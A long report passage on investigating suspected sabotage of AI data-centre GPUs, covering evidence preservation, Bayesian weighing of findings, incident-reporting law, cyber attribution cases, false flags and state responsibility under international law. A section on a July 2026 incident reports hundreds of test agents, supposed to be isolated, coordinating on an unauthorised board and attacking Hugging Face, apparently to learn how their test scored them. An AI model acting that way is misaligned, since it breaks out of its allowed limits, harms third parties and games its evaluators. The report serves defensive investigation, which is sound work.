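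The last step is to try to reproduce the fault on spare boards disconnected from the network, some running the suspect firmware and others the approved version. If only the boards with the suspect firmware fail in repeated tests, the firmware is very likely the cause.

Software faults are often quick to test. Cloudflare confirmed its diagnosis within hours by restoring an older version of the file. Failing to reproduce a hardware fault is much weaker evidence, because some faults take years to develop. Titan's failures peaked after it had been in service for three and a half years.

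### Restoring service without losing evidence

The operator will want to replace the dead boards, reinstall the software and restart training as soon as possible. All of this can erase evidence, but keeping everything untouched could leave thousands of working GPUs idle.

Setting aside a sample of servers is usually a good compromise. Suppose a site with 100,000 GPUs has lost 1,000 of them, in 125 servers. It could keep ten of the dead servers, which would not reduce its computing power, and ten healthy ones for comparison. The healthy ones hold 80 GPUs, or 0.08% of the site. Losing them permanently would set the company back only about eight hours, by the growth formula used earlier. Staff could send the other 115 dead servers for repair once they had copied the logs and firmware and photographed the boards.

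A hurried recovery can also cause more damage. If the cause is still present, replacement GPUs may fail too, and workers who misunderstand the fault may make it worse, as they did at Aurora. It is safer to restart a small group of GPUs first and monitor it with instruments that do not depend on the suspect systems.

An operator can sometimes restore part of the service before it understands the fault. Cloudflare bypassed the failing software for some services at 13:05, which reduced errors more than an hour before it stopped distributing the bad file. This worked because the bypass left the evidence intact.

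The investigator may not have the authority to make these decisions. CyrusOne had outsourced facilities work at roughly 50 North American data centres to the property company Jones Lang LaSalle, while clients such as CME ran their own computers. Mondaq recommends that contracts assign security responsibilities in advance. The contracts should also specify who can delay a restart and who keeps the failed parts.

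### Weighing the findings

Investigators rarely find a single piece of evidence that settles the matter. They can combine several with Bayes' rule, which in terms of odds is:

odds after a finding = odds before × P(finding if sabotage) / P(finding if accident)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. It measures how much more often the finding would turn up after sabotage than after an accident.

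The figures in this example are invented. Suppose one unexplained loss in 1,000 is sabotage, whether by an insider or an outsider, so the odds of sabotage are 1 to 999. Investigators then find unauthorised firmware on the failed servers, which is 200 times more likely if the loss was sabotage than if it was not. The odds rise to 200 to 999, a probability of about 17%.

Then they find that the power meter was repeating old readings. A frozen recording device could cause this by accident, but suppose the repetition is 50 times more likely under sabotage and, in accidental cases, is unrelated to the firmware. The odds of sabotage rise to 10,000 to 999, a probability of about 91%.

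It may be easier to follow with a million imaginary losses:

| Evidence | Sabotage cases that fit | Accidents that fit | Probability of sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unexplained loss | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
| Unauthorised firmware (80% of sabotage, 0.4% of accidents) | 800 | 3,996 | 17% |
| Firmware and an independent second finding (50% of sabotage, 1% of accidents) | 400 | 40 | 91% |
| Firmware and a related second finding (50% of sabotage, 40% of accidents with such firmware) | 400 | 1,598 | 20% |

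The last row shows what happens when the findings are not independent. Suppose the second finding is an unapproved login shortly before the first failures. On its own, this might also be 50 times more likely under sabotage than in an accident. But a contractor who installed test firmware without permission would have had to log in, so among cases where such firmware is present, the login is common even in accidents and only 1.25 times more likely under sabotage. An investigator who multiplied by 50 would report a 91% probability of sabotage when the correct figure was 20%.

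The likelihood ratio for each new finding has to take account of the findings already counted. In practice, the investigator can ask whether one innocent explanation would cover both the new finding and the earlier ones.

The failure of Cloudflare's status page during an unrelated incident was a coincidence. A large company has so many systems that one will often break while staff are dealing with a separate problem. Before treating such a failure as a clue, staff should ask how often they would find something equally odd on an ordinary day.

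Evidence for an accident lowers the probability of sabotage in the same way. Suppose investigators have put that probability at 91%, and the laboratory then finds corroded resistors like Titan's on the dead boards. If this finding is 100 times more likely after an accident than after sabotage, the probability of sabotage falls to about 9%. The firmware and the frozen meter would still need an explanation, but they would probably be unrelated to the dead GPUs.

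The result also depends heavily on the starting estimate:

| Sabotage among unexplained losses | After the firmware | After the independent second finding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 67% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 17% | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2% | 50% |

No case has been publicly confirmed, so nobody has good data for the first column. Two careful investigators could agree on every finding, yet one could be almost certain of an attack while the other thought it about 50% likely. Investigators should state their starting estimates and show how much their conclusion depends on them.

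### Who has to be told

Reporting deadlines arrive long before this work is finished. The EU's main cybersecurity law, the NIS2 directive, can apply to both data centre operators and cloud providers. According to Mondaq, it requires a first notification shortly after the operator becomes aware of a significant incident, followed by more detailed reports on the impact, root causes and repairs. Article 23 sets the deadlines, and member states have to put them into national law.

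In the US, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) requires covered companies to report serious incidents to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, but only once CISA's final rule takes effect. IAPS described the rule as still forthcoming and urged the government to ensure it covered AI data centres. An American operator therefore has to check whether the rule is in force and whether it applies to its sites. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted separate rules in 2023 for companies listed on American stock exchanges.

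| Rule | Whom to tell | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | The national incident response team or another designated authority | Early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware, fuller notification within 72 hours, final report within a month of that notification |
| CIRCIA, once the final rule applies | CISA | 72 hours after the company reasonably believes that a covered incident has occurred |
| SEC rules | Investors, through a public filing | Four business days after the company decides that the incident is material |

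The NIS2 early warning, due within 24 hours, must indicate whether the operator suspects a malicious act. By then, staff may have copied the logs but are unlikely to have examined any boards. They can honestly report a suspicion if they separate it from what they have confirmed and correct it later. If the incident is ongoing when the final report is due, the operator submits a progress report instead. An operator whose investigation took more than a year, as Titan's did, would need that option.

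NIS2 covers serious disruptions whatever the cause, so even an accident can be reportable. The American rules concern cyber incidents, so an operator's duty to report depends on what it thinks happened. CIRCIA requires a report once the operator reasonably believes there was an attack, but does not say how probable the attack must be for that belief to be reasonable. A company that puts the probability at 17% could argue that it has to report or that it doesn't, and has commercial reasons to wait.

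Contracts may require the operator to inform clients and insurers, sometimes before it has to inform the authorities. The operator can also choose to warn the manufacturer and other companies. If another site finds the same unauthorised firmware on its own dead GPUs, a contractor's forgotten test version becomes a much less likely explanation.

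## Identifying the attacker

Once investigators are fairly sure that somebody destroyed the GPUs on purpose, they can try to identify the attacker. They trace the attack to the machines used, then to the person operating them, then to the organisation that person works for, and finally to a state. They can be certain of one step without knowing anything about the next.

Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* uses an invented attack on an American military computer in San Francisco to illustrate how difficult it is to identify an attacker. The attack comes from a computer in Arkansas that belongs to Karen, who is 84. George, a Chinese citizen and a member of a Russian crime group, has taken over her computer and controls it from Greece. The group's head is a close friend of an officer in the FSB, Russia's security service. When the two had dinner two weeks earlier, they did not discuss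 hacking, but the officer mentioned that he was having problems with some activity at the San Francisco site.

An investigator who looked only at the machines would trace the attack to Arkansas and Greece. George's passport points to China, and his associates point to Russia. Even people who knew all these facts could disagree about whether the Russian state was responsible, because that depends on what the officer wanted and what his friend did about it.

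How far the victim has to trace an attack depends on its aims. It can block an attack if it knows which machines are involved, but the police need a name to arrest somebody, and a government that wants to retaliate needs to know which state to hold responsible.

### The evidence for each link

The victim's logs usually show the address of the last computer in the attacker's path. In the San Francisco example, investigators would ask Karen's internet provider who was using that address at the time. The provider may not know, because it keeps such records only briefly or because many customers share one address. Each computer further back in the path has another owner, possibly in a country that refuses to help.

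Defenders can prepare to identify attackers by setting up decoy computers, which Lin says let them watch how an intruder behaves and recognise the same intruder later. Intelligence agencies can also place monitoring tools in networks that a likely attacker would use. Such tools reportedly helped the US attribute the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures to North Korea.

Investigators often rely on an attacker's carelessness to get from a machine to a person. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) describes how a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike traced an intruder who used the name "cpyy". Registration data connected the name to a man called Chen Ping. His online photo albums included a folder called "office", which contained pictures of military hats and nearby buildings. The researcher matched the pictures to the Shanghai headquarters of a Chinese army unit. Some other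 security companies are more sceptical of this kind of research.

Attackers' working hours are another clue. When the US indicted five Chinese army officers in 2014, prosecutors noted that the hackers' malware checked for instructions during Shanghai business hours and stopped at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends. That schedule fits office work in Shanghai, but Rid and Buchanan warn that such patterns are easy to fake.

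Linking an organisation to a state usually requires intelligence from outside the victim's network. In the Moonlight Maze case, American investigators discovered in 1998 that foreign spies had broken into the Defense Department, NASA and several universities. The digital evidence alone did not settle who was responsible. A military task force added intercepted communications, human sources and old aerial or satellite images of suspect buildings, to see whether anybody had recently installed communications equipment there. It attributed the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. Access to such intelligence is Rid and Buchanan's main reason for thinking that states with strong intelligence agencies are better at attribution than even the most capable companies.

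*A Guide to Cyber Attribution*, from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2018), sorts the evidence into five kinds. It ranks tradecraft, meaning the attacker's working habits, as the most important because habits are harder to change than tools.

| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Working habits | The same people carried out earlier attacks | Rivals can imitate habits that companies have published |
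| Infrastructure, such as servers and web addresses | Several attacks share an operator; rental records may lead to a person | Attackers rent, share and hijack machines |
| Malware | Two programs share an author, if the code is rare | Widely available tools point to nobody |
| Intent | Who stood to gain | Several states may gain from the same attack |
| Outside sources, such as company reports and academic research | Connections that the victim cannot see | Companies and researchers may repeat each other's mistakes |

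Rare code was the decisive evidence linking Duqu, a spying program that researchers found in 2011, to Stuxnet. The two programs shared key modules, and whoever wrote Duqu must have had access to Stuxnet's original source code, which was not public. Researchers were therefore reasonably sure that the same people had written both, but this did not by itself identify a state.

Other evidence supports little more than an educated guess. Richard Clarke, a former American cyber security official, thought Stuxnet felt like the work of "a team of Washington lawyers", because it checked carefully that it had reached the right target before doing damage. A state whose lawyers had to approve sabotage might well build such checks into its malware, but so might anybody who wanted to avoid discovery.

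### How sure is sure?

Analysts express how good their evidence is through confidence levels. In the 2018 guide, high confidence means that the evidence leaves no reasonable doubt and no reasonable alternative. Moderate confidence means that the evidence is clear and convincing, with only a circumstantial case for anybody else. Low confidence means that more than half of the evidence points one way but there are significant gaps. (Some of this wording comes from the courts, although legal standards of proof are a separate matter.)

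Many companies use a similar scale. Sophos' *Explanation of Confidence and Estimative Language* adapts one from the same American office and reserves high confidence for judgements based on consistent, high-quality reports from several sources, with few gaps.

Confidence is different from probability. Suppose a data centre has lost thousands of GPUs to sabotage and only two states had an obvious reason to attack it. An analyst might think one of them was 80% likely to be responsible but have low confidence in this figure, because a single intercepted message could change it greatly. Governments often express probability in words. When Britain blamed Russia's military for the NotPetya attack, it used "almost certainly", which on the British government's scale means at least about 95% likely.

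Uncertainty also builds up along the chain. Suppose investigators are 95% sure that they have found the right machines. If they are right, they are 90% sure who operated them, then 90% sure which organisation that person worked for, and finally 80% sure that a particular government ordered the attack. The probability that the whole chain is correct is:

0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 0.62

The probability that the government is responsible could be higher than 62%, since investigators might have identified the wrong officer but the right country. They might also have evidence that implicates the government directly, such as a recording of a minister ordering the attack. The 2018 guide therefore advises analysts to give separate judgements for the country of origin, the devices or online identities, and the people who directed the attack.

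### Four destructive attacks

Four public cases give some idea of how long it takes to identify an attacker. None involved GPUs, but all disabled many machines or the controllers that ran them.

NotPetya spread through an update to Ukrainian accounting software in June 2017. It looked like ransomware, which locks data until the victim pays, but its victims had no practical way to recover their files. It soon spread beyond Ukraine and caused damage that the White House put at about $10 billion. Within days, the Slovak security company ESET linked it to a known group of hackers. The British and American governments did not publicly blame Russia until February 2018, and they said little about how they knew. A US indictment in October 2020 charged six named officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service.

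In February 2022, about an hour before Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, an attack disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems belonging to customers of the American company Viasat. Viasat sent out almost 30,000 replacements. Researchers at the security company SentinelOne noticed similarities between the malware and an earlier program that the FBI had linked to Russia, but said they had only medium confidence that the two were connected. The US government publicly attributed the attack to Russia on 10 May 2022 (Kuehn, 2023).

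The case most like the destruction of GPUs began on 25 October 2023. Over three days, somebody permanently disabled more than 600,000 routers belonging to customers of a single American internet provider, which had to replace them. *The Pumpkin Eclipse*, by Lumen's Black Lotus Labs (2024), reported the attack seven months later. Nearly half of the modems on the provider's network had disappeared from internet scans. Lumen had high confidence that the attack was deliberate, but found no connection with any known state group. The attacker had used widely available malware, perhaps to avoid revealing their identity.

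On 29 December 2025, attackers struck more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturer and a large heat and power plant. CERT Polska, one of Poland's national incident response teams, says in its *Energy Sector Incident Report* that the aim was purely destructive. Grid operators lost contact with the farms, but the farms kept generating electricity. At the power plant, security software stopped the malware.

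| Attack | Scale | Time to public attribution | Who was blamed | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | About $10 billion of damage worldwide | Nearly eight months | Russia's military | Little from governments at first; similarities to earlier malware; a detailed indictment after three years |
| Viasat, 2022 | Tens of thousands of modems | 75 days | Russia | Timing just before the invasion; similarities to earlier malware |
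| American routers, 2023 | More than 600,000 routers | No public attribution | Nobody | Clear evidence of a deliberate act, but common malware and no link to a known group |
| Polish energy sites, 2025 | More than 30 farms, a manufacturer and two heat and power plants, one of them disclosed later | 32 days, by CERT Polska | A group linked to the FSB, though ESET and others blamed a different group | Infrastructure and malware that point to different groups |

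Rid and Buchanan argue that governments put more effort into attribution when an attack does more damage. The router attack fits this poorly if damage is measured by the number of broken devices, since it disabled far more than the Viasat attack did. But the Viasat attack came at the start of a war, when governments already had an obvious suspect and a reason to speak. No political event explained why the American provider's customers lost their internet connection. A government may have identified the culprit and not said so publicly.

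The operator of an AI data centre could find itself in the provider's position, with a lot of dead hardware and strong evidence that the damage was deliberate, but an attacker who left behind only common tools and had no history that anyone recognised. Investigators would then have little besides motive to identify the attacker.

### Two Russian suspects in Poland

CERT Polska and ESET attributed the same attack on Poland to different groups. The Hacker News (2026) reports that CERT Polska named Static Tundra, which it links to the FSB's Center 16. Static Tundra is also known as Berserk Bear and Dragonfly, among other names. ESET attributed the attack with moderate confidence to Sandworm, the GRU group behind NotPetya. The industrial security company Dragos also had moderate confidence in a suspect other than Static Tundra.

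The teams disagreed largely because they gave most weight to different evidence. ESET compared the data-wiping malware with programs Sandworm had used before. CERT Polska relied more on infrastructure, because the servers, hijacked routers and traffic patterns overlapped with those of the FSB group. It considered the similarities to Sandworm's malware too general to prove anything.

The suspects' past behaviour favours ESET's attribution to Sandworm, which has a long record of destructive attacks, including some on Ukraine's power grid. CERT Polska described the Polish attack as the first publicly known destructive act by its own suspect, an FSB group, according to Euromaidan Press' *Poland traces December cyberattacks on 30 energy sites to Russian spy agency*. However, the FSB group had long been interested in energy companies and had shown that it could attack industrial equipment.

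Both teams could be partly right. One group might have broken in and passed its access to the other, or the two might have shared a programmer. At the large heat and power plant, CERT Polska found suspicious activity from March to July 2025 and again late in the year. It thought the same people were likely responsible for both, but could not fully confirm this. The word "group" is also slightly misleading, because what companies track is a set of attacks that analysts have decided to put together. Rid and Buchanan note that different methods can make the same campaign look larger or smaller.

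The two teams disagree about which organisation was responsible, but this matters less than it seems to for a government deciding how to respond, because the FSB and the GRU both belong to the Russian state. If one team had named Russia and the other China, any response would have been very risky.

Even the first link can be hard to establish, as it was at a second Polish plant, which supplies heat to about 50,000 people. Its turbine stopped on the same morning, while contractors were doing maintenance there, so staff assumed the contractors had made a mistake and reported the event only for information. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* explains that the CERT Polska team treated the stoppage as a possible attack because they knew about the other attacks.

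The investigation took more than three months. The attacker had damaged the device used to get into the plant, and laboratory examination recovered nothing from it. Staff had restored other controllers to their factory settings to get the plant running, which shortened the outage but erased the logs. Investigators eventually traced the attack to a wind farm using records from the mobile network operator and from a router whose older software had kept its event history even after the attacker reset it.

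The mobile operator's records survived because neither the attacker nor the plant controlled them. At an AI data centre, the equivalent might be connection logs held by an internet provider, a cloud company or a contractor with remote access. The owner should know in advance who holds such records and for how long. The first suspicious activity at Poland's larger plant came about nine months before the attack. Logs covering only the last 90 days before the attack would have started at the end of September and missed everything from the spring and summer.

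### Planted evidence

A false flag is evidence an attacker plants to make someone else look responsible. The best-known cyber example is Olympic Destroyer, the malware that disrupted the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, on 9 February 2018. It knocked out the Games' website and Wi-Fi, and some spectators could not print their tickets.

Security researchers soon found similarities between Olympic Destroyer and malware from North Korea, China and Russia. The North Korean connection looked strongest. Programs often contain a hidden header that records which software tools built them. The header in part of Olympic Destroyer was identical to one in malware from Lazarus, a North Korean group, and matched no other known program's.

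*OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry* (Kaspersky, 2018) showed that the header was forged. The header described tools from the late 1990s, but the program contained features from a much newer version of those tools. Somebody had copied the header from the Lazarus program without making the rest of the file match.

The political context did not fit North Korea very well either. It had sent a delegation that included Kim Jong Un's sister, and was using the Games to improve relations with the South. Russia had a clearer grievance, because the International Olympic Committee had banned its national team over doping.

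Exposing the forgery made North Korea a less likely suspect but did not prove that Russia was guilty, since anyone could have copied the header. The attackers had disguised their network less carefully than their program. Greenberg (2019), in *The Untold Story of the 2018 Olympics Cyberattack*, describes how Michael Matonis, a researcher at the security company FireEye, traced that network. He started with an infected document from the attack and found others built in the same way. Their servers led him to a web domain that hackers had also used against American election officials in 2016, in a campaign that US prosecutors had attributed to the GRU.

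The 2020 indictment over NotPetya also covered Olympic Destroyer, but it came more than two and a half years after that attack. Unnamed American officials had told the Washington Post within about two weeks of the attack that Russia was responsible and had tried to make it look North Korean. This supports The Cipher Brief's argument that attackers use false flags less to fool intelligence agencies than to weaken the public's trust in attribution, and with it the political will to respond. If so, even a clumsy forgery can be useful, because an accused government can point to the conflicting evidence.

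An attacker can also mislead investigators without forging anything. In October 2019, British and American agencies revealed that Turla, a Russian group, had taken over Iranian hackers' tools and servers and used them to spy on other countries. A victim that traced the intrusion to those servers would have found real Iranian infrastructure. The same problem would arise if a state broke into a rival's hacking operation and used it to sabotage a data centre.

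Attackers have to keep a deception consistent across everything investigators might examine, including the malware, the servers and their working hours, and one mistake can expose it. Rid and Buchanan see this as an advantage for the defender, but add that good attribution takes time. Companies that published their suspicions in the first days after the Olympics had not yet found the attackers' mistake. After an attack on a major AI project, political leaders might also want an answer within days.

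### Suspects in an attack on AI hardware

Before examining any evidence, investigators could probably write a short list of states that might destroy a rival's GPUs. The attack would require expertise in both hardware and hacking, and the main motive Hendrycks and colleagues describe in MAIM applies to states that fear a rival's AI project.

The skill an attack requires can greatly narrow the list of suspects, as Stuxnet suggests. Its developers needed detailed knowledge of Natanz and probably a set of IR-1 centrifuges for testing. Rid and Buchanan conclude that no private group, and few governments, could have managed this. An attack on GPUs would probably narrow the list less, because an attacker can buy the same servers as the victim and test on them. Access to the particular site would be harder to get, but an employee or contractor could supply it. When Rid and Buchanan wrote in 2014,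 insiders were the most common cause among the few known cases of successful, deliberate sabotage of industrial control systems. They advise investigators to suspect an insider more strongly if the attack needed knowledge that outsiders could not easily get.

A short list of suspects also makes it easier to frame somebody. Suppose states A and B are racing to build superintelligence, and state C fears them both. If C destroyed A's GPUs, A would immediately suspect B, so C would need to plant only a little evidence. C might benefit twice, because A would lose hardware and could then retaliate against B.

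Evidence that B had the motive and technical ability to attack does not help A tell whether B is guilty or C has framed it. B would have both in either case, since C would choose to frame B because the accusation was believable. By Bayes' rule, neither finding changes the odds between the two explanations.

A would therefore need evidence that C could not easily fake. Signs of B's hackers at the site months earlier would help, especially if another company had recorded them before anyone had a reason to plant them. They would not be conclusive, since B might have been spying while C prepared the sabotage. The best evidence would probably come from inside B's government. If B had ordered the attack, its officials would have discussed it beforehand, whereas if C had framed B, they would be surprised and would try to find out what had happened. Only an intelligence agency is likely to have access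 to this evidence, so an AI company investigating alone might never narrow the short list to one suspect.

Framing B is also risky for C. If A's intelligence agency discovered the deception, C would have made enemies of both leading powers. C would also have to hide its involvement from B, which would have a strong reason to help prove its innocence. A false flag may therefore be less likely in practice than the simple logic implies, but missing one could have serious consequences.

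### The attack on Hugging Face

The short list above assumes that a sophisticated attack has a government behind it, but AI agents probably carried out the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that a large group of its own agents was probably responsible, and moved to contain them.

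OpenAI had been testing the hacking abilities of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little human direction. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, both came out on 26 August. METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

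These records gave investigators the attackers' own account of what they were doing, which the victim of an attack almost never has. METR examined how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together, and concluded that their main aim seemed to be to understand how the test scored them, rather than to steal the answers. A victim would find that motive very hard to guess. Even with the records, METR had to infer it, because the reasoning that an AI model writes down may not fully reflect why it acts.

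The case changes what investigators should expect to find at each link of the chain. Lin's account includes a particular person at the keyboard, but here tracing the machines led to an organisation with no human hacker in between. The organisation had not ordered the attack, and no state was behind it.

Some usual signs of a state attacker could also be misleading. Rid and Buchanan suggest that repeated attacks on a target after one has already succeeded may indicate a large organisation with confused management. Hundreds of AI agents working at once could plausibly leave a similar pattern. They could also operate through the night, which would make office hours useless as a clue, and do work that once required a well-funded team.

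The Hugging Face attack was an intrusion into a company's systems, so it is not evidence that AI agents have destroyed GPUs. But after a suspicious loss of hardware, asking the main AI developers to search their own records would be a small burden compared with the harm of wrongly accusing a state. OpenAI found that its agents were involved four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Such a search depends on the developer keeping good records and being willing to admit what it finds, so outside access like METR's is valuable. A developer controlled by a hostile government might refuse to search.

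A state could be responsible for an attack even if investigators found that an AI agent had carried it out. A government could tell agents to sabotage a data centre, and they might leave the same traces as agents that had escaped a test. Investigators would still need to find out who had started the agents and what instructions they had received.

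## Establishing state responsibility and deciding whether to announce it

Investigators who trace an attack to a hacker, a company or an AI agent still have to show that a government is responsible for it. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, divides attribution into factual or technical, legal and political aspects. The legal aspect concerns when a state is responsible for someone's actions. The political aspect includes whether the victim's government should accuse anyone publicly.

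### Three standards of proof

The evidence that convinces a government that a rival destroyed its GPUs may not persuade anyone else, and evidence that persuades its allies may not be enough to win in court.

A government sets the standard of proof for its own decisions and can use everything it knows in making them. It might spy more closely on a suspect it thinks is 60% likely to be guilty, but want to be much surer before retaliating.

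To persuade allies and the public, the government needs evidence that it is willing to show them. Suppose that states B and C are the only suspects and are equally likely to be responsible. The malware is four times as likely to look as it does if B was responsible than if C was, and a secretly recorded conversation is 50 times as likely. If the two findings are independent, the odds that B was responsible are 200 to 1, a probability of about 99.5%. Anyone who knows only about the malware should put the probability at 80%. The government could share the recording with a few close allies, but everyone else would have to decide how far to trust its word.

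Courts apply the strictest standard. The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, requires "fully conclusive" evidence for charges of exceptional gravity. In its 2007 ruling on Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia, it held that the same standard applies to proving that the acts were the state's. The court found that Serbia had not committed genocide but had broken its duty to prevent it (Palassis, 2017). For that second charge, it required a high level of certainty that matched the seriousness of the charge. The court has never ruled on a cyberattack, so nobody knows how grave it would consider the destruction of a data centre.

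One of the court's 2003 decisions gives some idea of how it might treat technical evidence. In 1988 an American warship struck a mine in the Persian Gulf. The US blamed Iran, because other mines found in the area had serial numbers that matched Iranian ones. The court called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". Malware that shares code with a state's earlier tools is similar evidence, and anyone can copy code once it is public.

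The court accepts indirect evidence. In 1949 it held Albania responsible for failing to warn British warships about mines in its waters, although Britain could not show who had laid them. Britain had little access to evidence on Albanian territory, so the court allowed it to rely more on inference, provided the inference left no room for reasonable doubt. A victim of hacking could argue that it faces the same difficulty.

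The court can hear a case only if both states accept its jurisdiction, so a ruling on sabotaged GPUs is unlikely. But the law still affects how a victim may respond. It permits countermeasures, which are acts short of force that would otherwise be unlawful, intended to make the offending state stop or repair the harm. A victim that takes them against the wrong state has broken the law.

Governments have agreed on some general principles about accusations. A group of UN experts wrote in 2015 that accusations against states "should be substantiated", and that evidence that an attack was launched from a state's territory or computers may not be enough to blame that state. Experts from 25 countries, including the US, China and Russia, repeated both points in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021). States have agreed to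 be guided by these reports (United Nations, 2025).

The agreement does not specify how much evidence an accuser needs or who should see it. American and British government lawyers have argued that states have no legal duty to publish their evidence. A government can therefore claim that it has substantiated an accusation even if only its own officials have seen the evidence.

### When an attack counts as a state's act

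The standard rules on state responsibility are the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). They are not a treaty, but courts and governments widely rely on them. Under these rules, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations.

The easiest case is an attack by a state organ, such as an army unit or an intelligence service. The state is responsible for what its organs do in their official capacity, even if they exceed their authority or disobey orders. If an intelligence officer has orders only to spy on a data centre but also destroys its GPUs, the officer's state is responsible for the destruction. The same rule covers a private company that the state's law empowers to exercise governmental authority.

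For other private people, Article 8 requires that they acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Any one of these is enough. In Lin's San Francisco example, the victim would have to show that the Russian officer's remark over dinner was an instruction to his friend's crime group.

A state is generally not responsible for the acts of people outside its organs who clearly go beyond the job it gave them. If a hacker hired only to spy on the data centre destroys the GPUs, the state might not be responsible, although it would be if one of its intelligence officers did the same. However, a state that effectively controlled the operation remains responsible even if the hacker ignored particular instructions.

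A state can also become responsible for an act afterwards by acknowledging it and adopting it as its own, though merely praising it is not enough. In 1979 militants seized the American embassy in Tehran and held its staff hostage. Iran's leader, Ayatollah Khomeini, then announced that the occupation would continue until the US met certain demands, and the court ruled that this made the occupation an act of the Iranian state.

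War on the Rocks' *Attribution and Secrecy in Cyberspace* (2016) distinguishes the secrecy needed to carry out an attack from the political decision whether to claim credit for it. A government that ordered covert sabotage would presumably avoid claiming responsibility, but one that wanted its rival to know who had destroyed the GPUs could admit it privately. The victim's government might never tell the public.

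Governments that knowingly tolerate hackers are harder to classify. The 2021 UN experts expect a state to take reasonable steps once it knows that somebody is using its territory for a wrongful cyberattack, but not to monitor everything that happens there. This is one of their voluntary norms, and states disagree about whether it is also a binding duty. If it is, a state could be responsible for failing to stop an attack that was not its own act, much as Serbia was for failing to prevent genocide.

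### A contractor paid by an intelligence service

Suppose a hacking company receives most of its income from state B's intelligence service and disables a data centre in state A. Whether B is responsible depends on how much control the law requires.

In 1986, the International Court of Justice set a strict test for holding a state responsible for the acts of an armed group it supports. Nicaragua had sued the US over its support for the contras, a rebel force that the US had financed heavily and helped with planning. The court held the US responsible for that support, but not for everything the contras did. The US would have been responsible for the contras' violations of the law only if it had "effective control" of the particular operations in which they occurred.

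In 1999 a UN criminal tribunal used a looser test in the trial of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb. To decide whether the fighting in Bosnia counted as an international conflict, the tribunal asked whether Yugoslavia had "overall control" of Bosnian Serb forces. Yugoslavia had to help plan and supervise their military operations as well as pay and equip them, but it did not have to direct each operation.

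| What B's intelligence service did | Effective control | Overall control |
|---|---|---|
| Paid the company and supplied hacking tools | No | No |
| Also helped to plan and supervise the company's work in general, but not this attack | No | Yes, if the test covers hacking companies |
| Chose the data centre and directed the attack | Yes | Yes |

The choice of test matters in the middle row, which may also be the situation investigators are most likely to face. Payment records, shared tools and years of cooperation could show a close relationship between the company and the service. To show that the service directed this particular attack, A would probably need messages about it or a witness.

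The tribunal argued that international law has no reason to demand a high degree of control in every situation. Under a strict test, a government can avoid responsibility for work it arranges through contractors by leaving the details to them. A loose test, however, could make a government responsible for an attack that no official had requested, because contractors sometimes act for themselves. In 2025 American prosecutors charged employees of i-Soon, a Chinese hacking company, and said that it had carried out some intrusions at the request of Chinese security agencies and others on its own initiative, hoping to sell what it stole.

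The International Court of Justice rejected overall control as a test of state responsibility in 2007. It noted that the tribunal had been trying an individual and had not needed to decide when states are responsible. The tribunal itself applied its looser test only to groups organised like armed forces. For a private individual or a loosely organised group, it required specific instructions or later public approval. A hacking company has managers and employees but is not organised much like an army. A government that based its case on overall control would therefore rely on a test that the Court has rejected and that might not cover the contractor anyway.

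State A would do better to look for proof of instructions. If A finds a message in which the service told the company to disable that specific data centre, A does not need to show control.

### Whether destroying GPUs is a use of force

The UN Charter forbids states from using force against one another but does not define force. The 2021 experts confirmed that the ban applies to cyber operations but did not set a threshold for when one counts as force.

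The Tallinn Manual 2.0 (2017) is the most detailed attempt to set a threshold for when a cyber operation counts as a use of force. It represents the opinions of legal experts convened by NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia and does not bind any government. The experts treat a cyber operation as a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a conventional operation that would count as one. They consider that physical damage to property normally qualifies unless it is trivial.

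Destroying 1,000 GPUs would very probably qualify. At an illustrative price of $30,000 each, the loss would be $30 million, and few lawyers would doubt that a missile strike causing the same damage qualified. A slow attack that added a few dozen failures over several months would be harder to classify, because the damage might be too minor.

A GPU can also be unusable without visible damage, for example if an attacker has corrupted its firmware beyond repair. The manual's experts generally treat equipment that needs new physical parts the same as damaged equipment. They could not agree on equipment that stops working but recovers once somebody reinstalls the software. An attack that only cut off a site's electricity for a day would therefore be a weaker case than one that ruined its GPUs, even if both halted the same training run.

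Governments disagree on several points that would affect the response:

- **Self-defence.** The Charter allows a state to defend itself by force against an "armed attack". The International Court of Justice reserves this term for the gravest uses of force, while the US claims a right of self-defence against any unlawful use of force. Some of the manual's experts thought that Stuxnet had been an armed attack because it damaged centrifuges, but others did not.
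- **Economic harm.** France and the Netherlands have said that a cyber operation might be a use of force even if it damages nothing physically. Other governments look mainly for death, injury or destruction.
- **Sovereignty.** France considers that a cyberattack can violate its sovereignty without amounting to force. Britain argues that no separate rule of this kind exists for cyber operations. Under the British view, a small attack on GPUs might be lawful unless it broke another rule, such as the ban on coercive intervention in a state's affairs.
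- **The laws of war.** China has urged caution in applying the rules on self-defence and armed conflict to cyberspace, because it fears that they could legitimise cyber war. In their paragraph on the subject, the 2021 experts mention states' "inherent right" to take measures that the Charter recognises, but avoid the word "self-defence".

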